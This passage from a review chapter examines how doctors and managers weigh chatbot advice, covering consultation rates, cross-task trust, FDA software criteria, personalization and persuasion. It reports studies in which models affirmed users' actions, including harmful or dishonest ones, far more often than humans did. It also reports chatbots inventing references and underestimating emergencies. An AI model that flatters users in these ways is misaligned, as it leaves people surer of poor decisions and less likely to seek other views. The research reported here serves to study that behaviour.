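The clinicians were also impatient with hedged answers. Faced with a ranked list of diagnoses, one asked, "Okay, but which one would you actually do?" Another said a percentage didn't correspond to any decision they made. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study lowered their confidence when a model sounded unsure, but these clinicians mostly ignored the doubt and picked one option. Part of the pressure on chatbots to sound certain therefore comes from their users.

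Clinicians read the chatbot's answers more closely when the researchers changed the task. Five of the 12 had to write a note to an imaginary specialist, summarising the case and asking a question, and then give it to the chatbot. They checked whether the chatbot had identified the main problem, and one objected to the order of the steps in its answer. These five were different people from the seven who had used the chatbot freely, and they were following instructions, so writing the note may not fully explain the closer reading.

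The same five also looked at 14 mock-up screens that showed a recommendation as a table, a set of cards, a score or a diagram. They liked layouts that displayed every factor at once, and said that a diagram let them see why the system had ruled out an option. Long written explanations rarely prompted that kind of scrutiny. This evidence is mostly comments on designs that nobody used to treat a patient. It suggests that doctors might question a recommendation more readily in a plain table than in good prose, but a researcher would have to plant errors in both to test this.

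## A single tool for any question

A clinician who uses a chatbot to look up a dose can also ask it about a rash, a referral letter or next month's rota. Breadth here means that one tool can answer questions from any field, whenever the user chooses to ask. A drug alert covers only drug orders and appears without the doctor asking for it.

Because chatbots can take questions on any subject, they could influence more decisions than earlier systems did. People could also give each answer more weight if a chatbot's help with one task leads them to trust it on another.

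### Reach and weight in an invented hospital

Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors in a hospital place 1,000 drug orders in a day. Alerts appear on 100 of them, and the doctors accept 10, so the alerts change at most 1% of orders. Suppose the doctors also make 1,000 decisions that a chatbot could help with and consult it on 200. If its answers change a quarter of those 200 decisions, they change 50, or 5% of the 1,000.

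The alert figures are realistic. In the Seoul emergency department, Park and colleagues counted 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders, a rate of 10.5%, and several hospitals have override rates of about 90% or more. The chatbot figures are guesses, and the table shows how the result changes as they vary.

| Share of decisions on which doctors consult the chatbot | Decisions changed if it moves 5% of those | If it moves 10% | If it moves 25% |
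|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 40% | 2% | 4% | 10% |

If doctors followed the chatbot's advice only as often as they accept alerts, 10% of the time, but consulted it on 20% of decisions, it would change 2% of all decisions, twice as many as the alerts do. If they consulted it on fewer than 4% of decisions, it would change fewer decisions than the alerts, even if they followed its advice on a quarter of those they brought to it.

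Chatbots may change fewer than a quarter of the decisions doctors ask them about. OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 studies, concludes that the chatbot often reinforced clinical decisions rather than altering them. If a chatbot changed only 5% of the decisions doctors asked about, they would have to consult it on 20% of all decisions for it to change as many as the alerts do.

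### How often clinicians consult chatbots

Surveys show that most doctors now use AI, but not how many of their decisions involve it. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports on an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of nearly 1,700 physicians. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% used AI in their work in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. These figures cover every kind of AI tool, including those that write up visits. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), and only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

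Doctors are also using AI more often. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software, 52% of doctors reported using generative AI every day. The share using AI several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, according to the company's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*.

The number of questions doctors ask gives a rough consultation rate. According to The New York Times' *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026), more than half of American physicians regularly use OpenEvidence, and the company says it received 30 million questions and consultations from them in May 2026, nearly twice as many as six months earlier. The United States has about a million doctors, so half a million users would each ask about 60 questions a month, or three per working day. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and makes four decisions about each, that is just under 4%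 of decisions, roughly the rate at which the chatbot and the alerts break even in the example.

That estimate is rough, and it may be too high for OpenEvidence alone. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) reports that about 60% of searches are about what to do for a patient. The rest are presumably for general information. But the estimate also leaves out doctors' use of other chatbots.

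In an experiment, doctors consulted chatbots far more often. According to a press release from OpenEvidence, researchers at Stanford and Harvard gave real clinical cases to 101 physicians and let one group use any tool they liked. That group used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of responses and all other outside AI tools for 19.8%, so chatbots may have been used for up to 42% of responses. The company has an interest in these figures, and physicians probably look things up more when they know researchers are assessing their answers than they would in a busy clinic.

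At the other extreme is a chatbot that Stanford's hospitals built into their patient records. Stanford offered it to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025 (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). Within about three months, 1,075 people had completed the required training, but only about 100 used the chatbot on a given day, asking about three questions each. That is about one question a day for every 23 clinicians with access. Clinicians mostly asked for a summary of the patient's record or a fact from it, so most answers were information rather than advice.

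By these figures, today's consultation rate ranges from well under 1% to about 40%, depending on the tool and the setting. The 20% in the invented example is possible but probably too high for an ordinary day's work. If use keeps growing as fast as OpenEvidence reports, the average doctor could reach 20% within a few years.

### Trust carried from one task to another

A manager who finds that a chatbot writes excellent emails might trust its view on closing a factory. This would be reasonable with a human colleague, because people who are good at one kind of office work tend to be competent at others, but language models' abilities vary more from task to task.

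In one Stanford pilot, a language model summarised patients' histories before visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic, and reviewers judged two thirds of the summaries usable. In another, a model drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses, and only one in eight was usable. Someone who had seen only the clinic's summaries would have expected far too much of the nurses' ones, since both tasks involved summarising patient records. Shah and colleagues also report that most models they tested wrote clinical documents and messages to patients well but struggled with decision support. Users are therefore likely to judge a chatbot by the tasks it does best.

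Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its ability on others. They collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations after seeing a model get a question right or wrong. These changes were consistent enough for software to predict, so people weren't simply trusting the model with everything after one success. But the models' strengths didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes had encouraged people to use them where they failed.

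Doctors seem to be more careful, at least in what they tell interviewers. In Ruprecht's *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, Ida Sim, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, said that ChatGPT "is like your crazy uncle", and other doctors quoted there also preferred chatbots built for medicine. *How Medical AI Has Fundamentally Changed How Physicians Research*, by the market-research firm ZoomRx, reports that 61% of physicians systematically check AI answers against other sources. Neither source observed doctors at work, and people tend to overstate how much they check.

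Distrust can spread between tasks too. People can become averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, so a doctor who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference might ignore its correct warning about a drug interaction. A drug-alert program can lose a doctor's trust only on drug orders, but one bad answer from a chatbot could make the doctor somewhat less likely to follow its advice on any subject.

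Trust probably transfers only partly between tasks, and experience in a user's own field should limit the transfer. Vafa and his co-authors measured people's expectations rather than the weight they gave to advice. A researcher could measure that weight by giving one group of doctors good answers to drug questions and another group bad answers, then comparing how far each group moved towards the same chatbot's advice on diagnosis.

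### What a chatbot doesn't know about the patient

Alert software reads the patient's record, so the doctor doesn't have to describe the patient. Most general-purpose chatbots have only the information the user types or uploads. If a doctor forgets to mention a patient's kidney disease, the chatbot may suggest a dose meant for someone with healthy kidneys.

A large trial has measured how much can go missing between user and chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. The trial worked as follows:

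1. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.
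3. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.
4. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, which were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+.

| | A relevant condition came up | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with participants | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model | Not reported |
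| Participants' final answers | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Using a chatbot made participants worse at identifying what might be wrong. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and chose the right course of action about as often.

The table shows that correct diagnoses were lost at two points. About a quarter were lost because participants described the scenario badly or the model misunderstood them. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. More than a third of the diagnoses were then lost because participants didn't include in their answers a condition the chatbot had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right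 ones.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants had a scenario about a bleed around the brain. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency room.

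The participants used the chatbots in late 2024, and those models are now old. In a New York Times report, reprinted by The Star as *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had phased out the model in the study. The spokesperson also said that current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. These claims rest on OpenAI's internal data.

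Follow-up questions should help some of the participants who missed the diagnosis because they described the scenario badly. They would help less when participants had the right answer on the screen and didn't use it. Better medical knowledge would help even less with naming the condition, since the old models already got nearly 95% right when given the whole scenario. It could help more with choosing the course of action, which the models often got wrong even with the whole scenario.

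Doctors should lose less information in the conversation than members of the public, because they know which symptoms matter. The trial also used invented illnesses, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully. Still, many participants received correct advice and gave it little or no weight, which is evidence against the idea that people simply do what a chatbot tells them.

Alert software has access to the patient's record but makes poor use of it. Park and colleagues blame the many irrelevant alerts in Seoul on fixed rules that ignore the individual patient's condition. In principle, a chatbot with access to the record would have both the facts and the flexibility to interpret them. Stanford's first chatbot required clinicians to copy text from the record, which limited its use, so its successor loads the record itself. Shah and colleagues estimate that the successor's summaries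 contained an average of 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such claim, so a doctor who checked a few might well conclude that the rest were safe.

### Testing a tool that has no single purpose

Breadth also makes a tool harder to test. A hospital can check a sepsis alert against past cases, as Wong and colleagues did for Epic's model, because the alert has one purpose. It can then keep counting overrides, which are an imperfect but continuous measure.

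Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a chatbot. Shah and colleagues grouped the questions that Stanford's clinicians asked and found 849 kinds of medical task. Of the 20 most common, only ten matched a task in MedHELM, a set of tests covering 121 medical tasks. The researchers concluded that no set of tests could anticipate every use, so they analyse logs of conversations and ask users to rate the answers. About 5% of users rate them, and a third of the ratings are negative. Users will often give a good rating, or none, to a wrong answer that looks right.

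Exam scores are a poor substitute for testing a chatbot with real users. Bean and colleagues tested the three models on medical licensing questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80% while the people using it scored under 20%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A developer who relied on either test would have badly overestimated how much the chatbot helped people.

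Logs are useful only if the hospital has them, and many doctors use chatbots that their hospital hasn't approved. Ruprecht calls these tools "shadow AI" and reports that some doctors upload patients' records to them, wrongly believing this is safe because the tools are described as compliant with HIPAA, the American law that protects medical records. The hospital also can't count how often its doctors follow advice from these tools, or find the patients affected if an answer turns out to be wrong.

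Hospital managers may not know how many of their doctors use chatbots. Nicholas Gavin, an emergency doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, saw three junior colleagues consult OpenEvidence about a puzzling patient during a night shift, according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. He soon learned that a third of the hospital's 9,000 doctors already used it regularly. The company has the questions its users ask, and the Harvard physician Anupam Jena is studying 90 million of them.

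### The American test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance dates from January 2026 and isn't legally binding. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

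1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's record, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

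The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts as an example of software that can be exempt. A sepsis alarm is not exempt, because it gives a specific diagnosis and the decision is urgent. Software that gives recommendations to patients isn't exempt either, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk products. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatments, but the FDA now won't enforce its rules on software that recommends one option, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

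The fourth criterion matters most for chatbots. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by describing in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built it and how well it did in tests. With each recommendation, the software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out anything missing. One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. The program fails the criterion because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

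Software for urgent decisions automatically fails the FDA's test, since the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it says gets worse under time pressure. But the agency still hasn't defined which decisions count as urgent, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

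Covington, a law firm, also points out that the guidance does not address AI. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) interprets this to mean that the FDA will judge generative AI and simple rules by the same test. Suppose a doctor gives a chatbot a patient's symptoms and asks which antibiotic to prescribe. If the chatbot names a drug and links to the guideline it used, the doctor can check the guideline, and the answer might pass. It would fail if the links led nowhere, as some chatbots' invented references do. It would also fail if the doctor uploaded a photograph of a rash, or if the patient had sepsis and needed the drug within the hour.

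The criteria apply to what the developer intends the software to do, but the user decides what a general-purpose chatbot is used for. The same program could meet all four criteria for one question and fail three for the next. Its developer can't list the information it needs, because that depends on the question, and can't report one accuracy figure that covers every use. If the developer doesn't market the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment, it may not count as a medical device. OpenAI's policies forbid using its products for tailored medical advice without involving a licensed professional, a condition that a doctor using the chatbot already meets.

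A system can also meet the fourth criterion even if doctors never review the basis for its advice, as long as they could. Most of the clinicians Rahdari and colleagues watched only scanned the chatbot's answers, and a link they didn't open wouldn't have protected them from automation bias.

### Chatbots made for doctors

Specialised medical chatbots fall between alerts and general-purpose chatbots in scope. OpenEvidence accepts only licensed clinicians and draws on articles from leading medical journals, but doctors can ask it any medical question. Its definite group of users and limited field make it easier to test than ChatGPT, though still much harder than a drug alert.

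Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They took 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare the answers without knowing which system had written them. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, usefulness, completeness, the quality of its sources and how easily they could verify the answer. The share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 25 to 39 percentage points.

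The questions may favour OpenEvidence, since they came from doctors who had already chosen it, presumably because it suited their needs. Jena, who is studying its query log, is also a co-author. The physicians rated the answers but didn't use them on patients, so the result can't show whether doctors who use OpenEvidence make better decisions. Still, its lead on sources and verification is what one would expect from a tool that relies on journals, and doctors need both to review the basis for a recommendation.

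Specialised tools may also fail in safer ways. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side*, tested how urgently OpenEvidence advised treating patients and found that it leaned towards caution. An earlier test had found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. OpenAI objected that this test didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Caution has its own drawback, since doctors learned to ignore drug alerts after getting too many unnecessary ones.

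OpenEvidence is free to doctors because drug and medical-device companies pay to advertise on it, so part of its income comes from firms that sell the treatments it discusses. Hospitals pay for their alert software and can adapt its rules, as the pharmacists in Riyadh did. But a doctor who opens OpenEvidence on a phone gets advice that the hospital hasn't reviewed.

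## Personalization and agreement with the user

A doctor who asks a chatbot about a painkiller can mention that the patient has kidney disease. The chatbot may also have stored, from earlier conversations, that the doctor works in a rural clinic and likes short answers. If the doctor adds, "I'm leaning towards ibuprofen", the chatbot may build its answer around ibuprofen. People call all of this personalization, but each kind could affect the weight of advice differently.

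Advice fitted to the facts of the case, such as the kidney disease, should be more accurate, so people have good reason to give it more weight. Advice fitted to a profile or memory of the user, such as the rural clinic, may be more practical or only more pleasant. Fitting advice to what the user already thinks is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or affirm the user regardless of the merits. The table compares what different advisers can do.

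| | Fits the facts of the case | Fits a profile or memory of the user | Fits the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts | Partly, by applying fixed rules to the patient's record | Rarely | No |
| Forecasting software | Partly, from each product's past sales | Rarely | No |
| Consultants | Yes, after time inside the firm | Yes, during the project | Yes |
| General-purpose chatbots | Yes, if the user supplies the facts | In some products | Yes |

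A clinical alert can hardly flatter a doctor, because it appears only when the software flags a problem with an order. A sales forecast doesn't depend on what the planner hopes to sell. Chatbots can flatter users and fit their advice to what users hope to hear, but human consultants could always do this too.

### Advice that uses personal information

The largest trial of personal advice from a chatbot comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people in the UK and proceeded as follows:

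1. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and filled in questionnaires on their mood and well-being.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, either about the topic they had chosen or, in the control group, about their hobbies. For half of those who discussed a personal topic, the chatbot also had their demographic details and their earlier answers.
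3. Two to three weeks later, participants reported whether they had followed any advice and filled in the well-being questionnaires again.

Of the people who had discussed a personal topic, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The rate was 77.7% when the chatbot had their personal information and 73.6% when it didn't. That information included both a profile of the user and facts about the problem, so the trial can't show which accounts for the four-point difference. Luettgau and colleagues suggest the effect could be larger in ordinary use, where a chatbot may draw on dozens of earlier conversations.

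People also followed advice on serious matters. More than 60% reported following advice to do something that would be hard to reverse, have large consequences or take a lot of time. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% did so.

These adherence rates are high, but they are self-reported. In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so part of the 75.6% probably reflects easy suggestions or a wish to please the researchers. Some participants may already have planned to do what the chatbot advised. But participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely to report following it, which suggests that some did change their plans. By contrast, participants in Bean and colleagues' study often ignored correct suggestions.

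Following the advice didn't make people noticeably better off. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. People who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Personal information slightly raised well-being at the follow-up, but only to the level of the hobby group.

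A later study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found that personalization at first made people less receptive to advice. In the study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a summary of a long questionnaire about their life and personality. People rated both personalized versions as much more tailored to them, but they didn't feel closer to those versions than to the unpersonalized one, or rate them as more useful or competent.

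On the first day, users of both personalized versions reported being less willing to take the advice than users of the plain one. Memory can't explain this result for the version that used summaries of earlier conversations, because there were none to summarize yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the instructions on how to personalize, which both versions received. Willingness rose in all three groups over the week, and about half of the questionnaire group's initial gap had closed by the fifth day.

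The two studies found modest effects in opposite directions. One plausible reason is that GPT-4o had participants' answers about the problem they wanted to discuss, whereas the questionnaire in the other study covered hobbies, life events and personality. If so, people respond to advice that better fits their case, and a profile alone adds little. Researchers who tailor a persuasive argument to the listener's profile are studying a different question, because they want the chatbot to change people's minds.

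### How often chatbots agree with their users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models affirmed something the user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and several that anyone can download. The researchers used three sets of questions:

- On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, people who had answered the same questions affirmed the user 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average, or about 87%.
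- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models affirmed the user in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked only posts where the forum had decided that the user was in the wrong, so the human rate was 0%.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, the models affirmed the user 47% of the time.

The paper's main figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it is a difference in percentage points. The rates also leave out answers that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice took a clear side, so the 87% rate doesn't mean that the models endorsed nearly everything people proposed.

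The models rarely told users outright that they were right. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. In an example from The Decoder, a user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-rated human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o praised the user's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that there were no bins.

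Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans, arguing that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social life, where people also flatter each other. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's team accepted that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at once. They had compared chatbots with strangers who had no stake in the matter because users often expect a chatbot to be neutral. The result also held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead of Reddit's. Whether friends and relatives would agree with the user more often than strangers do remains untested.

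Another objection is that some tests count politeness as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite human comments that told Reddit users they were in the wrong, so that the comments acknowledged the users' point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored as much more sycophantic on four common measures, including one for validating the user's feelings. Cheng's 2026 study is less prone to this problem because it measures whether an answer affirms the user's action rather than how warm it sounds, but a scorer could still mistake gently worded criticism for approval.

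Isley and colleagues also showed 200 people pairs of answers with the same verdict, one of them rewritten to be more considerate. Participants rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and preferred them even when they thought the person asking was in the wrong. Rewriting answers from models added only 0.13 points. An adviser can therefore win people over by disagreeing more considerately, without changing its opinion.

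### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how agreement affects users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an agreeable or a critical chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the agreeable groups' ratings differed from the critical groups', in points on a seven-point scale.

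| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects shrink as the conflict becomes more real, presumably because people hold firmer views about their own lives than about an invented quarrel. But the effects are still large enough to matter. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

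People also rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. A warm style did not change how strongly people believed they were in the right. Participants trusted replies more when they were labeled as written by a person, but the label didn't change the replies' effect, so those who trusted an AI less were still about as open to its influence. The effect was stronger among participants who considered the adviser objective.

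The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral group hard to design. Without one, the gap of 1.04 points could mean that agreement made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. If criticism caused most of the gap, the experiments are good evidence that chatbots can change people's minds by disagreeing, and weaker evidence that agreement entrenches their opinions. Participants also reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they went on to apologise.

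### A donation with real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, addressed two of these gaps. They included a group that received no advice, and the human advisers talked with users in the same way as the chatbot did, instead of posting comments on Reddit. Of their 572 participants, about 420 had a decision to make and the rest served as advisers. The experiment worked as follows:

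1. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and had to choose how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's choice with real money.
2. Those who were going to receive advice first stated how much they would probably give.
3. They then discussed the decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and knew which it was. A third group had no chat.
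4. Everyone made a final decision, and those who had received advice rated their adviser.

| | Chatbot | Person | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who affirmed the user's choice | 87% | 47% | |
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | |
| Advisers who suggested a sum | 63.9% | 33.3% | |
| Average sum suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | |
| Trust in the adviser, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | |
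| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |

Participants who talked to the chatbot trusted their adviser much more than those who talked to a person did (d = 0.92), and they found the advice more convincing (d = 0.91). Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. If the trust ratings follow a bell curve, the typical chatbot user trusted their adviser more than about 82% of the people who talked to a person trusted theirs.

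Donations didn't differ significantly between people advised by the chatbot and people advised by humans. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot and the human advisers suggesting nearly identical sums. The chatbot seems to have adapted to its users, because when the researchers asked it directly, with no user to advise, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

This explains why the chatbot's users gave about as much as people who had talked to a person, but not why advice made so little difference compared with no advice. Agreement is a likely reason. The chatbot never openly challenged a user's choice, and human advisers did so in only 3% of their conversations. The first sum people had in mind strongly predicted their final donation, and an adviser who accepts that sum gives them no reason to change it.

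Agreement seems to explain less of the chatbot's popularity. Users who thought it agreed with them more found its advice hardly more convincing (a correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect relation) and trusted it only slightly more (0.22). They may have been more impressed by its facts and reasons, which it offered far more often than the human advisers did. But people who saw their adviser as agreeable, whether it was the chatbot or a person, were less likely to think they were being manipulated.

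The experiment doesn't prove that chatbots leave decisions unchanged. The average donation was £4.6 lower with the chatbot than without advice, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The experiment also used only one task and one sum of money, and the conversations with the chatbot lasted about four minutes. The researchers told the model to give advice and stay on topic, not to persuade, so a chatbot told to raise money might have had more effect. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, but the donation results were the same when the researchers counted only those who did.

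### When the adviser already agrees

The weight of advice, the standard measure of influence, can't capture the effect of an adviser who agrees with the user. It divides the change in the user's estimate by the gap between the advice and the user's first estimate. Suppose a manager is leaning towards buying a competitor and values it at £40 million. If the adviser also says £40 million and the manager keeps that figure, the weight is 0 / 0. If the adviser says £40.5 million and the manager, encouraged, goes up to £41 million, the weight is 2, although the valuation has risen by only 2.5%. Researchers who calculate the ratio for each decision have to drop cases like these.

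The adviser can still affect how sure the manager is. Suppose the manager is 60% sure that the purchase is a good one, and an independent adviser endorses it. If that adviser endorses 80% of good deals and 20% of bad ones, then by Bayes' rule the manager should now be (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86% sure. If the endorsement instead comes from an agreeable adviser, who endorses 95% of good deals but also 80% of bad ones, the manager should be only (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 64% sure.

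A manager cannot tell from a single endorsement whether an adviser is independent or tends to agree with them. If the manager pays for an outside review whenever they are less than 75% sure, an endorsement from the agreeable adviser should still lead to a review. A manager who thinks the adviser is independent will skip it. The company then loses the opinion most likely to have stopped a bad purchase, even though the valuation did not change.

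Some evidence supports each step of this account, but nobody has tested all the steps together. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the agreeable AI as objective, fair or honest, so people seem to mistake agreement for independent judgment. The evidence on confidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' participants were surer that they were in the right after agreement than after criticism. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, average confidence in the decision was 82.7 with the chatbot, 83.4 with a human adviser and 78.7 without advice, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

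The evidence on whether chatbots discourage people from seeking second opinions is indirect. After five days of talking to the plain chatbot or the one with summaries of earlier conversations, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Users of the version with the questionnaire did not. The study had no group without a chatbot, so part of the change could come from answering the same questions twice. It also measured comfort, not how often people asked for advice. In Cheng and colleagues' study, agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If a chatbot never mentions that a competitor's staff are unhappy, a manager has less reason to ask anyone about them.

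Agreeing with users can make an adviser popular while changing their decisions very little, or it can entrench a decision that a good objection might have changed. The effect probably depends on how settled the person already is. Someone who has firmly decided to give £25 to charity will give about £25 whether or not the adviser approves. A manager who is 60% sure of a decision is still open to persuasion, and agreement could do real damage by ending the search for objections.

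Users and developers can reduce the risk by keeping a chatbot's judgment separate from its tone. Isley and colleagues found that telling models to be more considerate could also make them more deferential. When the researchers first anchored each model to its own independent judgments, its answers became much more considerate without becoming more deferential. A manager can do something similar by asking for an assessment of the purchase before stating a preference, although people often reveal their preference in how they describe a deal.

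## Persuasive argument

A chatbot can answer objections, which gives it another chance to persuade someone who rejects its first answer. If a manager asks for an assessment before stating a preference and then objects to the answer, the chatbot will reply with more reasons, as a consultant would. When a doctor types "has taken this for years" into an alert's override box, the system only logs the note and shows the same warning next time.

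### Informing, recommending and persuading

An adviser can inform or recommend without trying to persuade. Persuasion is argument chosen to change someone's mind. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on language models, similarly defines it as using language to influence what other people think or do.

Informing and persuading differ mainly in how the adviser selects reasons. Suppose a supplier delivered nine of its last 50 orders late, all nine during a week of floods. An analyst who only wants to inform a manager will mention the floods. One who wants the manager to switch suppliers will be tempted to leave them out, and can do so without saying anything false. The distinction also applies to chatbots, whatever they may or may not want. A chatbot persuades when its instructions or training favour arguments that move people towards a particular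 conclusion.

Persuasion can do harm even when it leads to a good decision. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), writing for Google DeepMind, treat the process of persuasion as a possible source of harm in itself. If a chatbot flatters a manager into choosing the better supplier, the firm gains, but the manager has learned nothing that would help with the next choice.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

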